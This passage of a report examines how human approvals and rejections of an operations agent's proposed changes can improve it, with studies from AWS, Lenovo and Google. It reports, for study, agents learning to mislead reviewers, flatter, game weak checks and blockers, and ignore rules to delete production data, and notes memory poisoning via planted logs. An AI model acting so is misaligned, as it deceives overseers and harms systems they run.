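Experts can also estimate what a rejected change would have done. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes this approach in medicine, where treatment decisions determine whether doctors can observe a patient's recovery. It scores predictions against observed outcomes where they exist and against experts' estimates elsewhere. The retailer should likewise keep estimates separate from observed results. Its experts should make their first judgement from the evidence available at the time, before they learn how the incident ended.

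The steps an operator took instead are often the easiest evidence to collect, because the ticket already records them. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) tested this with a software team at AWS. When an engineer closed a ticket, an agent compared its own first assessment with the steps the engineer had recorded, then posted a comment suggesting edits to the runbook. The method assumes that any difference between the assessment and the recorded steps reveals a gap in the documentation. That assumption would be right for the retailer's first rejection, where the runbook should mention the network link. On the third day, however, the method could turn the finance department's request into a permanent instruction not to restart the database. And if an engineer closes idle connections and payments recover, her fix worked, but a restart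 might have worked too.

Differences between reviewers can also help. The 2018 paper on expert consistency describes a method by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses cases where human decision-makers disagree. Suppose the on-call rota assigns similar proposals to a strict engineer, who rejects 30%, and a lenient one, who rejects 10%. The extra changes that the lenient engineer approves show roughly how some of the strict engineer's rejections would have turned out. The method needs many similar proposals and a rota that doesn't give one engineer all the difficult shifts. It might work for adding servers, but the retailer restarts its order database too rarely for it to work there. It also can't show how changes that everyone rejects would have turned out.

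### Why the rejection rate is not the error rate

Managers may want to read the rejection rate as the share of the agent's proposals that were bad. But reviewers miss bad proposals, so even a count of correct rejections is too low. If c is the catch rate, the share of all proposals that were bad is

p = correctly rejected share ÷ c

Suppose reviewers correctly reject 1% of proposals and catch bad ones at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, 13.6%. Then about 7.4% of proposals would be bad (1% ÷ 13.6%). Of every 1,000 proposals, reviewers would have stopped 10 bad ones and approved about 64 other bad ones.

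This result depends on several assumptions. The 1% must include only rejections that a later check confirmed as correct, and the catch rate must come from reviewers and faults like those in the real work. A rate measured on dangerous coding commands may be far off for database restarts. With a catch rate of 50%, the same 1% would mean that only 2% of proposals were bad. The 1% and the catch rate must also describe the same stage, so if a dry run removes some proposals first, the 7.4% applies only to those that reached the reviewer. The company should also leave out expired proposals and count a resubmitted proposal once.

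A small seeded-fault test gives only a rough estimate of how many faults a team catches, so the estimated share of bad proposals is rough too. If a team caught ten of 20 seeded faults and correctly rejected 1% of proposals, anywhere between 1.4% and 3.3% of proposals could have been bad.

If nobody has checked which rejections were correct, the calculation also needs the false-alarm rate f, the share of good proposals that reviewers reject. The harmless versions in a seeded-fault test can supply it. With R as the total rejection rate,

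p = (R − f) ÷ (c − f)

Suppose reviewers reject 3% of all proposals (R) and 50% of bad ones (c). If they reject 1% of good proposals (f), about 4.1% of all proposals were bad. If f is 2.5%, only about 1.1% were. A small error in f can therefore change the estimate about fourfold, so checking a sample of rejections by hand is usually a better use of time than refining the formula. A negative estimate means the inputs are inconsistent, perhaps because reviewers were more suspicious during the test than in normal work.

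The trend in the rejection rate can mislead as badly as its level, because rejections can fall while the agent's proposals get worse. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of bad proposals at first but only 20% six months later. If correct rejections fall from 1% to 0.6% of all proposals over that time, the share of bad proposals has risen from 2% to 3%.

The approval rate also depends on which proposals reach a reviewer. At Meta, engineers accepted 90% of the proposed updates to the agent's own instructions, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that this figure covers only updates that had already passed automatic checks and replay. It doesn't measure how good the raw proposals were.

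Verified outcomes offer a useful cross-check. If 64 of every 1,000 proposals are bad and go ahead, somebody should be finding damage. If careful checks find only ten harmful changes, then about 20 proposals were bad in total and the reviewers caught half of them, unless the checks miss most of the harm. The retailer's first check missed the warehouse, so the retailer should examine a sample of approved changes closely before it concludes that so few proposals were bad.

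### Google's Bronze, Silver and Gold data

Google collects part of its evidence by asking engineers to confirm which fixes were applied during an incident, a narrower question than whether to allow a change. Its software reconstructs what people did from chat messages, notes and typed commands. Once the on-call engineer declares the incident mitigated, the system suggests a structured description of each fix, which she accepts, modifies or rejects. Her answers are labels for past events, so a rejection means "we didn't do that", which is much less ambiguous than a rejection at an approval gate. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Google put the question into the normal incident workflow so that engineers wouldn't tire of a separate labelling task.

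Google sorts its labels by quality. Bronze labels come from simple automatic rules and are easy to produce but often wrong. Human experts verify Gold labels. Silver labels also come from software, but Google calibrates them against Gold and requires them to reach a minimum quality. To keep common incidents from crowding out rare ones in the Gold set, Google uses stratified sampling, which means dividing incidents into groups and drawing some from each.

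Most of Google's labels are imperfect, so it uses the Gold labels to estimate an agent's true precision, the share of its proposed fixes that are right. The paper gives neither Google's formula nor its results, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent proposes fixes for 1,000 incidents and the Bronze labels mark 800 as right, an observed precision of 80%. Experts check a sample from each group and find that 85% of the fixes marked right were right, as were 10% of those marked wrong. The estimate of true precision is then (800 × 85% + 200 × 10%) ÷ 1,000, or 70%. In this way, a few hundred expert checks can correct an estimate based on thousands of less reliable labels.

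The method also has weaknesses. An engineer at the end of a long incident may accept a ready-made description without reading it, just as she might approve a command, and Google doesn't report how often its engineers change or reject one. Google could test whether they read the descriptions by occasionally suggesting a fix that nobody applied. It also counts an agent's fix as correct only if it exactly matches the Gold label, down to the particular program and version. This rule denies credit for vague answers such as "roll back", but it would also deny credit for a different fix that was just as good.

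A Gold label also records what people did, which may not have been the best choice. For the retailer's incident, the label would be "restarted the order database", and an agent that proposed the same restart would be scored as correct. Unless the label also recorded the verified outcome, including the warehouse's call at 11:20, the agent would learn to repeat the restart that disconnected the dispatch system.

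## Ways to change an agent's behaviour after a decision

When a reviewer rejects a proposal, the approval gate blocks that change and logs the decision, but the agent stays the same. Using a language model doesn't change it, and each new incident normally starts a new session, in which the model receives its instructions and the latest alert but nothing from earlier sessions. Unless some system stores the rejection where the agent will see it in later sessions, the agent can make the same proposal the next day.

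Suppose that in the month after the warehouse's phone call, the retailer's agent proposes restarting the order database on three weekdays, at 10:30, 13:15 and 16:40. The engineers on call reject all three proposals, this time for the same reason. A restart during business hours stops payments and disconnects the warehouse, so it should wait for the maintenance window (20:00 to 06:00).

The right lesson is to close idle connections during the day and schedule the restart for 20:00, while an overgeneral lesson would be never to restart databases. Either would prevent a fourth rejection, so you can't tell from the rejection rate which one the agent has learned. You can tell from three other cases, which an agent that never restarts databases would get wrong. If the order database gets stuck at 3 a.m., a restart is right, and so is restarting the test copy at noon. If payments have stopped completely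 at noon, the agent should at least propose an immediate restart, because there is little left to interrupt.

The retailer can store the lesson in several places, listed here from the quickest to the most lasting.

| Route | What holds the lesson | Data needed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason returned in the session | The current session | One rejection with a reason | It disappears when the session ends |
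| Memory of past cases | A searchable store of records | One good record for each kind of case | Delete the record |
| Edited runbook or instructions | A document the agent reads | A few decisions that agree | Restore the previous version |
| Fixed rule | The approval gate | A few decisions and the system owner's consent | Switch the rule off |
| Learned blocker | A separate classifier | A hundred or more bad proposals, among many good ones | Switch it off, or correct the labels and retrain it |
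| Retraining | The model's weights | Many labelled decisions or scored attempts | Return to an earlier version of the model |

### Returning the reason in the same session

When the first engineer rejects the 10:30 restart, she can type "dispatch needs this database until 20:00". The gate adds her text to the agent's session, and the agent can then propose closing idle connections now and restarting at 20:00. The new proposal goes through the gate like any other. If the gate returns only "rejected", the agent has to guess what was wrong. It might submit the restart again with more evidence, or propose restarting the machine the database runs on, which would have the same effect.

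A returned reason can also make the agent abandon a correct diagnosis. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how language models react when a user contradicts their answers. Objections with fuller reasoning persuaded the models more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct, but they also produced better corrections overall than objections that gave only a different answer. A casual but confident objection was the most persuasive, changing 84.5% of answers. It was also among the least useful, because the share of wrong answers it changed was only 17 percentage points higher than the share of right answers it changed.

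Reviewers should therefore tell the agent the fact it was missing, rather than just saying "no, that's wrong". The engineer does this in the note about dispatch, without rejecting the diagnosis of full connections. But the note is lost when the session ends, so the engineer who gets the 13:15 proposal has to write it again.

### Searching a memory of past cases

To carry the lesson into later sessions, the retailer can save each decision as a record and let the agent search the records. Software converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new alert arrives, the software converts that too, finds the records with the closest embeddings and adds them to the agent's prompt. Papapanagiotou's slides about practice at Amazon, *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*, describe such a search over runbooks and tickets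 but report no results. The search includes a glossary of the company's own terms, since staff and documents often use jargon that a general model would misread.

The agent's original 11:01 proposal relied on a memory of this kind, a March note that matched the symptom but had no information about the warehouse.

The three new rejections could cause the opposite mistake. At 3 a.m., the alert again reports full connections on the order database, and the search returns three records of rejected restarts. The time of day is only a few characters in each record, so it barely affects the similarity. Because the search returns no approvals, the agent concludes that it shouldn't restart the database. To prevent this, the retailer can store the time as a separate field and filter on it before searching. It can also make the search return approved cases along with rejected ones.

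Deleting a bad record is easy, but if the agent relied on it in later incidents, the records of those incidents may repeat its conclusion. An attacker can also plant a log entry that the agent copies into a record and finds again weeks later. Each record should therefore list the earlier records the agent relied on, and only the gate should be able to write to the store.

### Editing runbooks and instructions

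A runbook edit turns several cases into one general statement that people can read and correct. The agent or an engineer drafts the edit, and the runbook's owner reviews it. The team then runs the agent on saved incidents with the old and new versions of the runbook, and releases the new version under its own number. D'Antonio and Xie's system at AWS drafts such edits from closed tickets.

For the order database, the runbook might now read: "Between 06:00 and 20:00, close idle connections and schedule the restart for 20:00. If payments have stopped completely, propose an immediate restart." An overgeneral version would be "Do not restart the order database". An engineer can spot the problem with that rule in seconds, which is the main advantage of changing the runbook over relying on a memory that holds thousands of records.

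Papapanagiotou's slides recommend versioning both the test incidents and the prompts, and repeating a cycle of testing prompts, releasing them, collecting feedback and refining them. Versioning the tests matters because a team that changes its test incidents and prompts together can't tell which change affected the score.

A language model can ignore written instructions, as PocketOS found when an agent ignored its rules and deleted a production volume. Instructions also accumulate. After a year of edits, the runbook may contain one instruction to wait until 20:00 and another to restart immediately if more than 95% of connections are in use, and the agent may follow either. Someone has to prune the runbook, and its owner may skim proposed edits just as reviewers skim commands. But there are far fewer edits than proposals, so it is more reasonable to ask the owner to read each one carefully.

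### Fixed rules in the gate

If the restart must never happen during the day without special permission, the rule belongs in the gate, where the agent can't ignore it. An engineer writes a rule that specifies the action, the target and the conditions. It denies a restart of the order database between 06:00 and 20:00 unless the person running the incident overrides it. Before installing the rule, she applies it to the past few months of proposals to see which ones it would have stopped. A second rule could approve in advance the closing of up to 50 idle connections.

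Bilal and colleagues point out that network engineers have mature tools for checking whether a planned change would break an invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as one site being able to reach another. These checks don't depend on whether the planner's reasoning was sound. A rule in the gate can likewise stop a daytime restart however persuasive the agent's explanation is.

Three rejections are enough to suggest a rule, but the justification has to come from whoever owns the database and knows when the shops and the warehouse operate. Rules are easy to switch off, and they usually fail because circumstances change and the rule doesn't. If the shops stayed open until 22:00 in December, for example, the gate would still allow a restart at 20:00. Rules therefore need an expiry date, as risk labels do.

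A rule that blocks daytime restarts of a service should cover every action with the same effect, such as restarting the host machine, because the agent may propose one of those instead. The rule doesn't change the agent, so the agent will keep proposing daytime restarts unless the approval gate returns the reason for each denial.

### A learned blocker

Some mistakes are hard to describe in a rule but easy for an engineer to recognise. A company can train a separate classifier on engineers' past decisions to recognise and block these mistakes. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on agents learning to play Atari games. The agents were far simpler than today's language models, but the experiment shows what such a classifier needs and how it fails.

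A person watched the agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would lead to an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic. The software replaced each blocked action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. It also recorded every situation and action, labelled by whether the person had blocked the action. The researchers trained an automatic blocker on these labels and set its threshold low, so that it would miss fewer dangerous actions even if it blocked more safe ones. The blocker then replaced the person and stayed on permanently.

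In Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden outcomes were simple, no catastrophe occurred. In Road Runner, which was harder, an early blocker worked for about 16 million frames, until the agent learned to score extra points by dying in a corner of the screen that looked unlike anything in the blocker's training data. The death rate then rose almost to the level without a blocker. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate to a twentieth.

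Saunders and colleagues also give a formula for the human time needed:

C = t × ρ × N

C is the total time a person spends, t is the time per case, ρ is the number of cases the person sees for each bad one, and N is the number of bad cases the blocker needs. In Pong, C was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting 120 bad cases would have taken 110 days.

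A retailer has the same problem, because a good agent makes few mistakes to learn from. If 2% of proposals are bad, ρ is 50, so finding 120 bad examples would mean reviewing 6,000 proposals, or 1,000 hours of work at ten minutes each. Engineers would do much of this review anyway, but at 50 proposals a week it would take more than two years. If they catch only half of the bad proposals, the other half enter the training data labelled as safe, and the blocker learns to let similar proposals through.

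The three rejected restarts are far too few to train a blocker on. Even with more examples, a blocker whose input contains the action and the target but not the time couldn't learn "not during business hours". At best, it could learn the overgeneral rule of blocking every restart of the order database. Saunders and colleagues suggest recording an explanation with each label, which could reduce the number of examples needed.

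They also trained some agents with large penalties for catastrophic actions but without blocking those actions, and these agents never stopped taking them entirely. In Pong, this happened because an agent that had learned to avoid the mistake gradually forgot how and had to make it again to relearn. Language models learn differently, but an agent that has stopped proposing daytime restarts may still start again after its next round of training, so the gate should remain.

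Later work in robotics gives learned blockers more to do. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method that treats the moment a person takes over a robot as a penalty, without assuming that the person's correction is the best possible. In its own system, a second agent, which learns alongside the first, decides when to intervene, how to correct the first agent and when to return control. A person can still take over from outside.

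### Retraining the model

Retraining alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The company turns each logged decision into a situation x (the alert, evidence and instructions) and a proposal y, labels the pair, and trains a copy of the model on the labelled pairs. It releases the copy if the copy does better than the original on incidents left out of the training. Companies can't retrain many of the models they rent, because they can't change the weights.

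Two well-known training methods both compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)]

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to proposal y in situation x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the frozen copy gives it. At the start, r is zero. It rises as training makes a proposal more likely and falls as training makes it less likely. If training halves the chance of the 10:30 restart, r for that proposal becomes about −0.69.

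The first method learns from pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual approach before it, developers first trained a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trained the language model to score well with it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both steps with one formula. For each pair, training tries to minimise

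loss = −log σ(β × [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

Here y₁ is the preferred proposal and y₂ is the other. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred proposal gains probability relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes the model most on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

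Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, dropped the need for pairs. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. It uses one label per proposal:

loss for an approved proposal = λ₁ × [1 − σ(β × (r − z))]

loss for a rejected proposal = λ₂ × [1 − σ(β × (z − r))]

The reference point z estimates how far the model has drifted overall from the frozen copy. Because of z, the model gains little by making everything more likely, so it has to learn what distinguishes the approved proposals. The weight λ₁ sets how much an approval counts, and λ₂ sets how much a rejection counts. With models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO on general tests, which included mathematics but not IT operations.

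KTO fits an approval log better than DPO does, because most incidents produce one proposal and one decision. DPO needs two answers to the same situation, which the log contains only when a reviewer edits a proposal. For example, if an engineer moves a restart from 10:30 to 20:00, her version and the agent's form a pair. The retailer shouldn't pair a proposal rejected on Tuesday with one approved on Friday, since the situations may have differed in ways that explain the decisions.

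Approval logs also tend to contain far more approvals than rejections. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that the approvals together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the rejections. With 970 approvals and 30 rejections, each rejection then needs 22 to 32 times the weight of an approval, so one mistaken rejection can count as much as 30 approvals. Where avoiding harm matters most, they suggest making the rejections together count for more than the approvals. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make models more factual, describes KTO as robust to such imbalance. But Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by discarding good examples, whereas an approval log is short of bad ones.

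KTO also gives little weight to examples that conflict strongly with what the model has already learned. This helps when those examples are mislabelled, but a single well-founded rejection among dozens of careless approvals looks much like a labelling error, so the model may learn nothing from it.

Neither formula uses the reviewer's reason, so training on three rejected restarts could make the agent less likely to restart anything in business hours, to restart the order database, or to restart anything at all. Contrasting examples, such as approved restarts at night and on the test copy, can correct for this. Without them, retraining is the method most likely to produce the overgeneral lesson, and the hardest to correct. Nobody can read the lesson in the weights or delete it separately, and going back to an earlier version of the model also discards whatever else it learned. For three rejections,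 a runbook edit and a fixed rule are the better choice.

### AOI and the failed diagnoses

An agent's failures may be its most useful training material, but they show only what didn't work. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to turn failed diagnoses into material an agent can learn from. The first author works at the company Gradient, and the others at several universities and firms. A model called the Observer selects what to examine next, a second component runs read-only commands, and a third makes changes using commands from a permitted list.

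The researchers used AIOpsLab, a benchmark of 86 tasks with faults in three applications running on live test clusters. In place of records from human experts, they used attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 49 tasks and failed 37. They trained a model called the Evolver on the successful attempts to write improved sequences of diagnostic commands. The Evolver then received each failed attempt, along with a description of the problem and a successful attempt at a similar fault, and wrote a corrected plan. The Observer, the agent that then tried the task, received this plan in its prompt but could depart from it.

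The paper's experiments trained both models only on successes. Failures became guidance in a prompt, which is closer to the memory approach than to retraining, even though the subtitle refers to turning failures into "training signals".

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), needs neither pairs nor human labels. The model produces several candidate answers, four in this case, and another language model scores them. Training then favours each candidate according to its advantage:

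A = (R − μ) ÷ s

R is the candidate's score, μ is the group's average score and s is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. For the Observer, 60% of the score depended on whether its reasoning followed from the evidence and whether it was examining the right part of the system.

The results below are for the 37 tasks that Sonnet had failed. All figures are percentages, and those for each type of task are averages over repeated runs.

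| Version | Average success | Solved at least once | Detecting a fault | Locating it | Finding the cause | Fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Observer | 24.9 | 54 | 50.0 | 26.2 | 7.3 | 0 |
| With corrected plans | 29.7 | 49 | 64.0 | 24.6 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Trained Observer | 33.5 | 49 | 64.0 | 21.5 | 29.1 | 0 |
| Trained, with corrected plans | 33.8 | 49 | 72.5 | 19.2 | 25.0 | 0 |

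The corrected plans made the untrained Observer more consistent, although the number of tasks it solved at least once fell. They added almost nothing after the Observer was trained. The researchers tested each plan on the same task the Evolver had written it for, so these figures measure how much a hint helps on a task after a failed attempt. They don't show that the agent would handle a new incident better.

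The Observer's training provides the better evidence of learning. The researchers trained it on 23 tasks and tested it on the other 63, of which 48 involved kinds of fault absent from the training. Average success rose from 33.7% to 42.9%, slightly above Sonnet's 41.3%. Almost all the gain was in detecting faults and finding causes. Success at locating the faulty component fell from 22.7% to 18.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute this fall in one place to the trained model exploring too much and in another to it stopping too early, and these explanations are hard to reconcile.

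Training didn't improve repairs either, and the success rate stayed at 14.3% on the seven repair tasks among the 63. The researchers explain that a separate component writes the repair commands, so training the Observer couldn't help. For a company whose reviewers approve changes, AOI is therefore evidence about better diagnosis, which should lead to better proposals but doesn't guarantee them. No person approved or rejected anything in these experiments.

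### Learning to please the reviewer

Suppose the agent had written two versions of its original 11:01 proposal, and the engineer rejected the one that listed the warehouse's dispatch system among the affected systems but approved the one that left it out. If the retailer used approval as the training signal, it would teach the agent to omit the dispatch system.

Training an agent on approvals makes it more likely to repeat whatever preceded approval. Because reviewers approve some proposals that only look safe, the agent can learn to make its proposals look safer without any intention to deceive. It might estimate shorter downtimes, cite past successes more often, or split one alarming change into several that look routine. The approval rate would rise, and managers could easily take that as a sign of improvement.

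Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing short programs. For the questions, they trained two versions, each with a reward that imitated human judgements. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and ten students ten minutes to judge each program, and paid them more for correct judgements.

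After the models were trained, people approved their output more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points for the two question-answering versions and 14.3 for programs, though the output was barely more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% for questions, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The students who checked the trained model's programs spent slightly longer on each one and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the students' tests. Its wrong answers to questions came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

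These numbers are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, may account for much of the result. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. But in the LessWrong version of their critique, they say they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The 24-point rise is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect in ordinary training, and the corrected experiment does not prove that there is no effect.

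Other evidence supports the general claim. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that the problem goes beyond flattery, because rewarding approval makes models indifferent to truth and leads them to produce empty rhetoric, unverified claims, evasive wording and statements that are true but misleading. "Minimal customer impact is expected", a common sentence in change requests, could be any of these.

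### Training on verified outcomes

An obvious alternative is to reward the agent for what happened after the change instead of what the reviewer thought of it. The retailer would then label the 11:04 restart as bad because it cut off the warehouse, even though the engineer had approved it. For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This supports rewarding outcomes, though the comparison comes from the same disputed project.

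Outcomes are slower to collect than approvals, and rejected changes have no outcomes. An agent can also exploit a weak check as easily as a hurried reviewer. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, an automatic test determined the reward for programs, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. If the retailer counts a cleared alert as success, restarting the database will score well every time, and so will raising the limit that triggers the alert. Training therefore needs the fuller check of a verified outcome, and the agent must not be able to alter that check.

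Simulated outcomes may help where real ones are missing. *RLHS* (2025) proposes using simulated hindsight to reduce the mismatch between what people reward and what they want. The retailer could rehearse a restart and show an engineer the result before she labels the proposal, though a rehearsal on a copy of the database would still not show the effect on the warehouse.

Whatever the training signal, the retailer needs to test each new version of the agent on incidents held out of training. It should split the training and test incidents by kind of fault, as Yang and colleagues mostly did, because a random split would put near-copies of the same incident in both sets. The test must also include cases where the rejected action is right, such as the stuck database at 3 a.m. and the complete loss of payments at noon. Experts who know how each incident ended should score the proposals, because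 the usual reviewers, under their usual time pressure, would give a more persuasive agent higher scores even if its proposals were no better.

The retailer can use the same incidents to test whether training has made the agent more persuasive. It can collect the wrong proposals that the old and new versions make, mix them with good ones, and show them to reviewers in a rehearsal without saying which version wrote which. The seeded faults that engineers wrote earlier aren't suitable for this test, because their wording doesn't change when the agent's does. If reviewers catch half of the old version's wrong proposals but only a third of the new version's, the retailer shouldn't release the new version just because its approval rate is higher. The new version may still be an improvement if it makes far fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will get past the engineer.

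## What studies show about improvement over time

The retailer could edit its runbook and add a rule to the gate within a day of the three rejected restarts. It is much harder to tell whether the agent proposes better changes six months later, and whether the feedback is the reason. A direct test would need an agent that works on real incidents, a feedback loop that gives it people's decisions or verified outcomes, and a similar agent without that loop for comparison. None of the studies in this section has all three, and the one that comes closest to testing human decisions in operations found no clear improvement.

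### Seventeen weeks at Amazon Web Services

The runbook experiment by D'Antonio and Xie ran for 17 weeks with a team of eight engineers who took turns on call for a data reporting service at AWS. They handled 232 tickets, 203 from automatic alarms and 29 from customers. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. During the first eight weeks (phase 1), it read each new ticket and posted advice. During the next nine (phase 2), it also suggested runbook edits after the team resolved a ticket. Engineers decided whether to make each edit, and they carried out the repairs themselves. The study therefore tests whether an agent improves when people approve changes to its instructions, not whether it learns from decisions about live changes.

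Adding up the paper's weekly figures gives these results:

| | Phase 1: advice only | Phase 2: advice and suggested edits |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Average days to resolve an alarm ticket | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Average days to resolve a customer ticket | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Runbook updates | 28 | 21 |
| Updates per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |

D'Antonio and Xie nevertheless report "a positive downward trend in MTTR". In phase 1, the average for alarm tickets did fall, from 12.9 days in week three to 0.7 in week eight, but week three was unusually bad, and the fall ended before the agent suggested any edits. In phase 2, the weekly average started at 4.7 days and reached 8.8 in week seven. Even without the slowest week of each phase, the average for alarms rose from 2.5 days in phase 1 to 3.7 in phase 2.

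The drop in runbook updates is more surprising, since the agent was now suggesting them. Engineers had twice as many tickets and probably less time for documentation. The runbook may also have had fewer gaps, because it had already grown by about 14,000 words in phase 1. The paper's discussion gives a total of 28 updates, but its tables add up to 49. Phase 1 had 28, so that total may date from before phase 2 ended.

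The paper doesn't show that the suggested edits slowed the team down either, because the agent's tools changed between the phases. It gives no resolution times from before the agent arrived, so it can't show whether the advice helped at all. Average resolution time is also a poor way to judge improvement over time, as Davidovič showed with simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report published by Google. According to *What are MTTx metrics good for*, a summary by the software vendor Blameless, average repair time got worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of the simulations for three companies, even though the simulated improvement always worked. A few very long incidents can outweigh many small gains, and phase 1 at AWS had only nine customer tickets.

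The agent typically posted its advice within 36 seconds, but the tickets then stayed open for days. Most of that time must have gone on things that faster advice couldn't shorten. D'Antonio and Xie say they would have preferred to measure time to diagnosis, but their ticketing system didn't record it.

D'Antonio and Xie also asked whether the suggestions made the runbook more specific. Their measure, which scores how distinctive each document's words are, fell slightly in both phases, though they doubt it captures specificity well. The engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it. Their review stopped at least one bad edit, an instruction to check a log file that didn't exist. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own feedback directly, because doing so can reinforce a wrong solution.

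### Learning from confirmed diagnoses at Lenovo

A much larger deployment used the results of repairs as feedback. In *OpsAgent*, Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that diagnosed 10,492 incidents in 53 days at the computer maker Lenovo, where some of them work. It covered about 25,000 pieces of infrastructure, from data-centre hardware to cloud platforms, so the setting resembles a hybrid estate more than most. Engineers read the agent's report and made the repair. If the repair worked, the diagnosis counted as confirmed, and the case was used to retrain the agent and added to a searchable store of past experience. After a failed repair, the agent investigated again.

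The agent's final diagnosis was right in 84% of incidents. It was right in 97% of the routine ones, which made up about 70% of the total, but in only 54% of the rest, even with up to three further attempts. Luo and colleagues say that the agent improved during the deployment. They report that some complex incidents that had needed several attempts later needed only one, and that the agent learned to diagnose some faults it had previously failed to diagnose. They don't give counts or weekly accuracy, though Lenovo's nearly 1,400 incidents a week would have been enough to calculate it, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was or whether it lasted.

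They also compare the agent's average of 126 seconds with the two and a half hours that three engineers used to spend on an incident, but the engineers resolved the incident, while the agent only diagnosed it.

Their laboratory test is better evidence of learning. It used 335 recorded incidents from three systems, and an answer counted as correct only if it got every requested detail right, such as the faulty component and the time the fault began. Luo and colleagues trained the agent on different shares of the incidents and always tested it on the same held-out ones:

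| Share of incidents used for training | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| 20% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 14.3% |
| 60% | 16.5% |

The language model and the test stayed the same, so neither a better model nor easier incidents can explain the rise. The rise was small in absolute terms, though, from 11 correct answers to 22 out of 133. The agent got 12.8% right with only the store of past experience and 10.5% with only retraining, but that difference is three incidents, too few to show which method is better.

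The training used the benchmark's known answers, which are more reliable than an engineer's approval. Luo and colleagues also divided the incidents at random, so similar ones could appear in both training and testing. The test shows that more examples helped this agent with faults in familiar systems, but not that it would keep improving as those systems changed. The agent proposed no repairs, so the test doesn't show whether its repairs would get better.

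More recent work hasn't filled the gap. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) reports that a system called OpsHarness named the right cause first in 74% of cases at one company, against 24% for the same models without it. OpsHarness begins by studying how the company's monitoring data are organised, so much of this gain may come from what it learns before it receives any feedback. In one production incident, an engineer confirmed the diagnosis in one line, and the update process began within the hour. This shows how quickly feedback can start an update, but one incident isn't enough to tell whether the update helped with later ones.

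*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes an agent in production that learns from the state of the running system, not from approvals. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) lists as future work a three-to-six-month production trial that would track resolution times and false alarms.

### Google's shorter incidents

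Google has published some of the strongest figures on AI assistance during incidents. One of its tools gives the on-call engineer a likely cause and suggests how to check it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the tool reduced mean time to mitigate by 10% in an A/B test, which compared similar incidents with and without it. A second tool builds a dashboard for each incident from more than a hundred automatic checks written by product teams. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a reduction of about 44% for the incidents this tool supports.

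The 10% figure is more trustworthy because it comes from an A/B test, which rules out many other explanations, but the paper doesn't give the number of incidents or a margin of error for it. The paper also doesn't explain how Google arrived at the 44%. The supported incidents may be unusually favourable, since teams are more likely to write checks for faults they already understand.

Both figures compare engineers who have a tool with engineers who don't, so neither measures whether the tools learn from decisions. The reductions could be real even if the tools never improved after their release. To measure learning, Google would have to show that the likely causes its tool suggests became more accurate as engineers corrected them.

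Google describes a feedback loop for AI Operator in which a language model compares the agent's actions with responses that experts have verified. In one example, the agent misdiagnosed an incident, and the model wrote a critique and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this a "self-improving feedback loop", but they publish no success rate over time. Google also tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents. This keeps the test up to date but makes trends harder to interpret, because a higher score in June than in March could mean that the agent improved or that the June incidents were easier.

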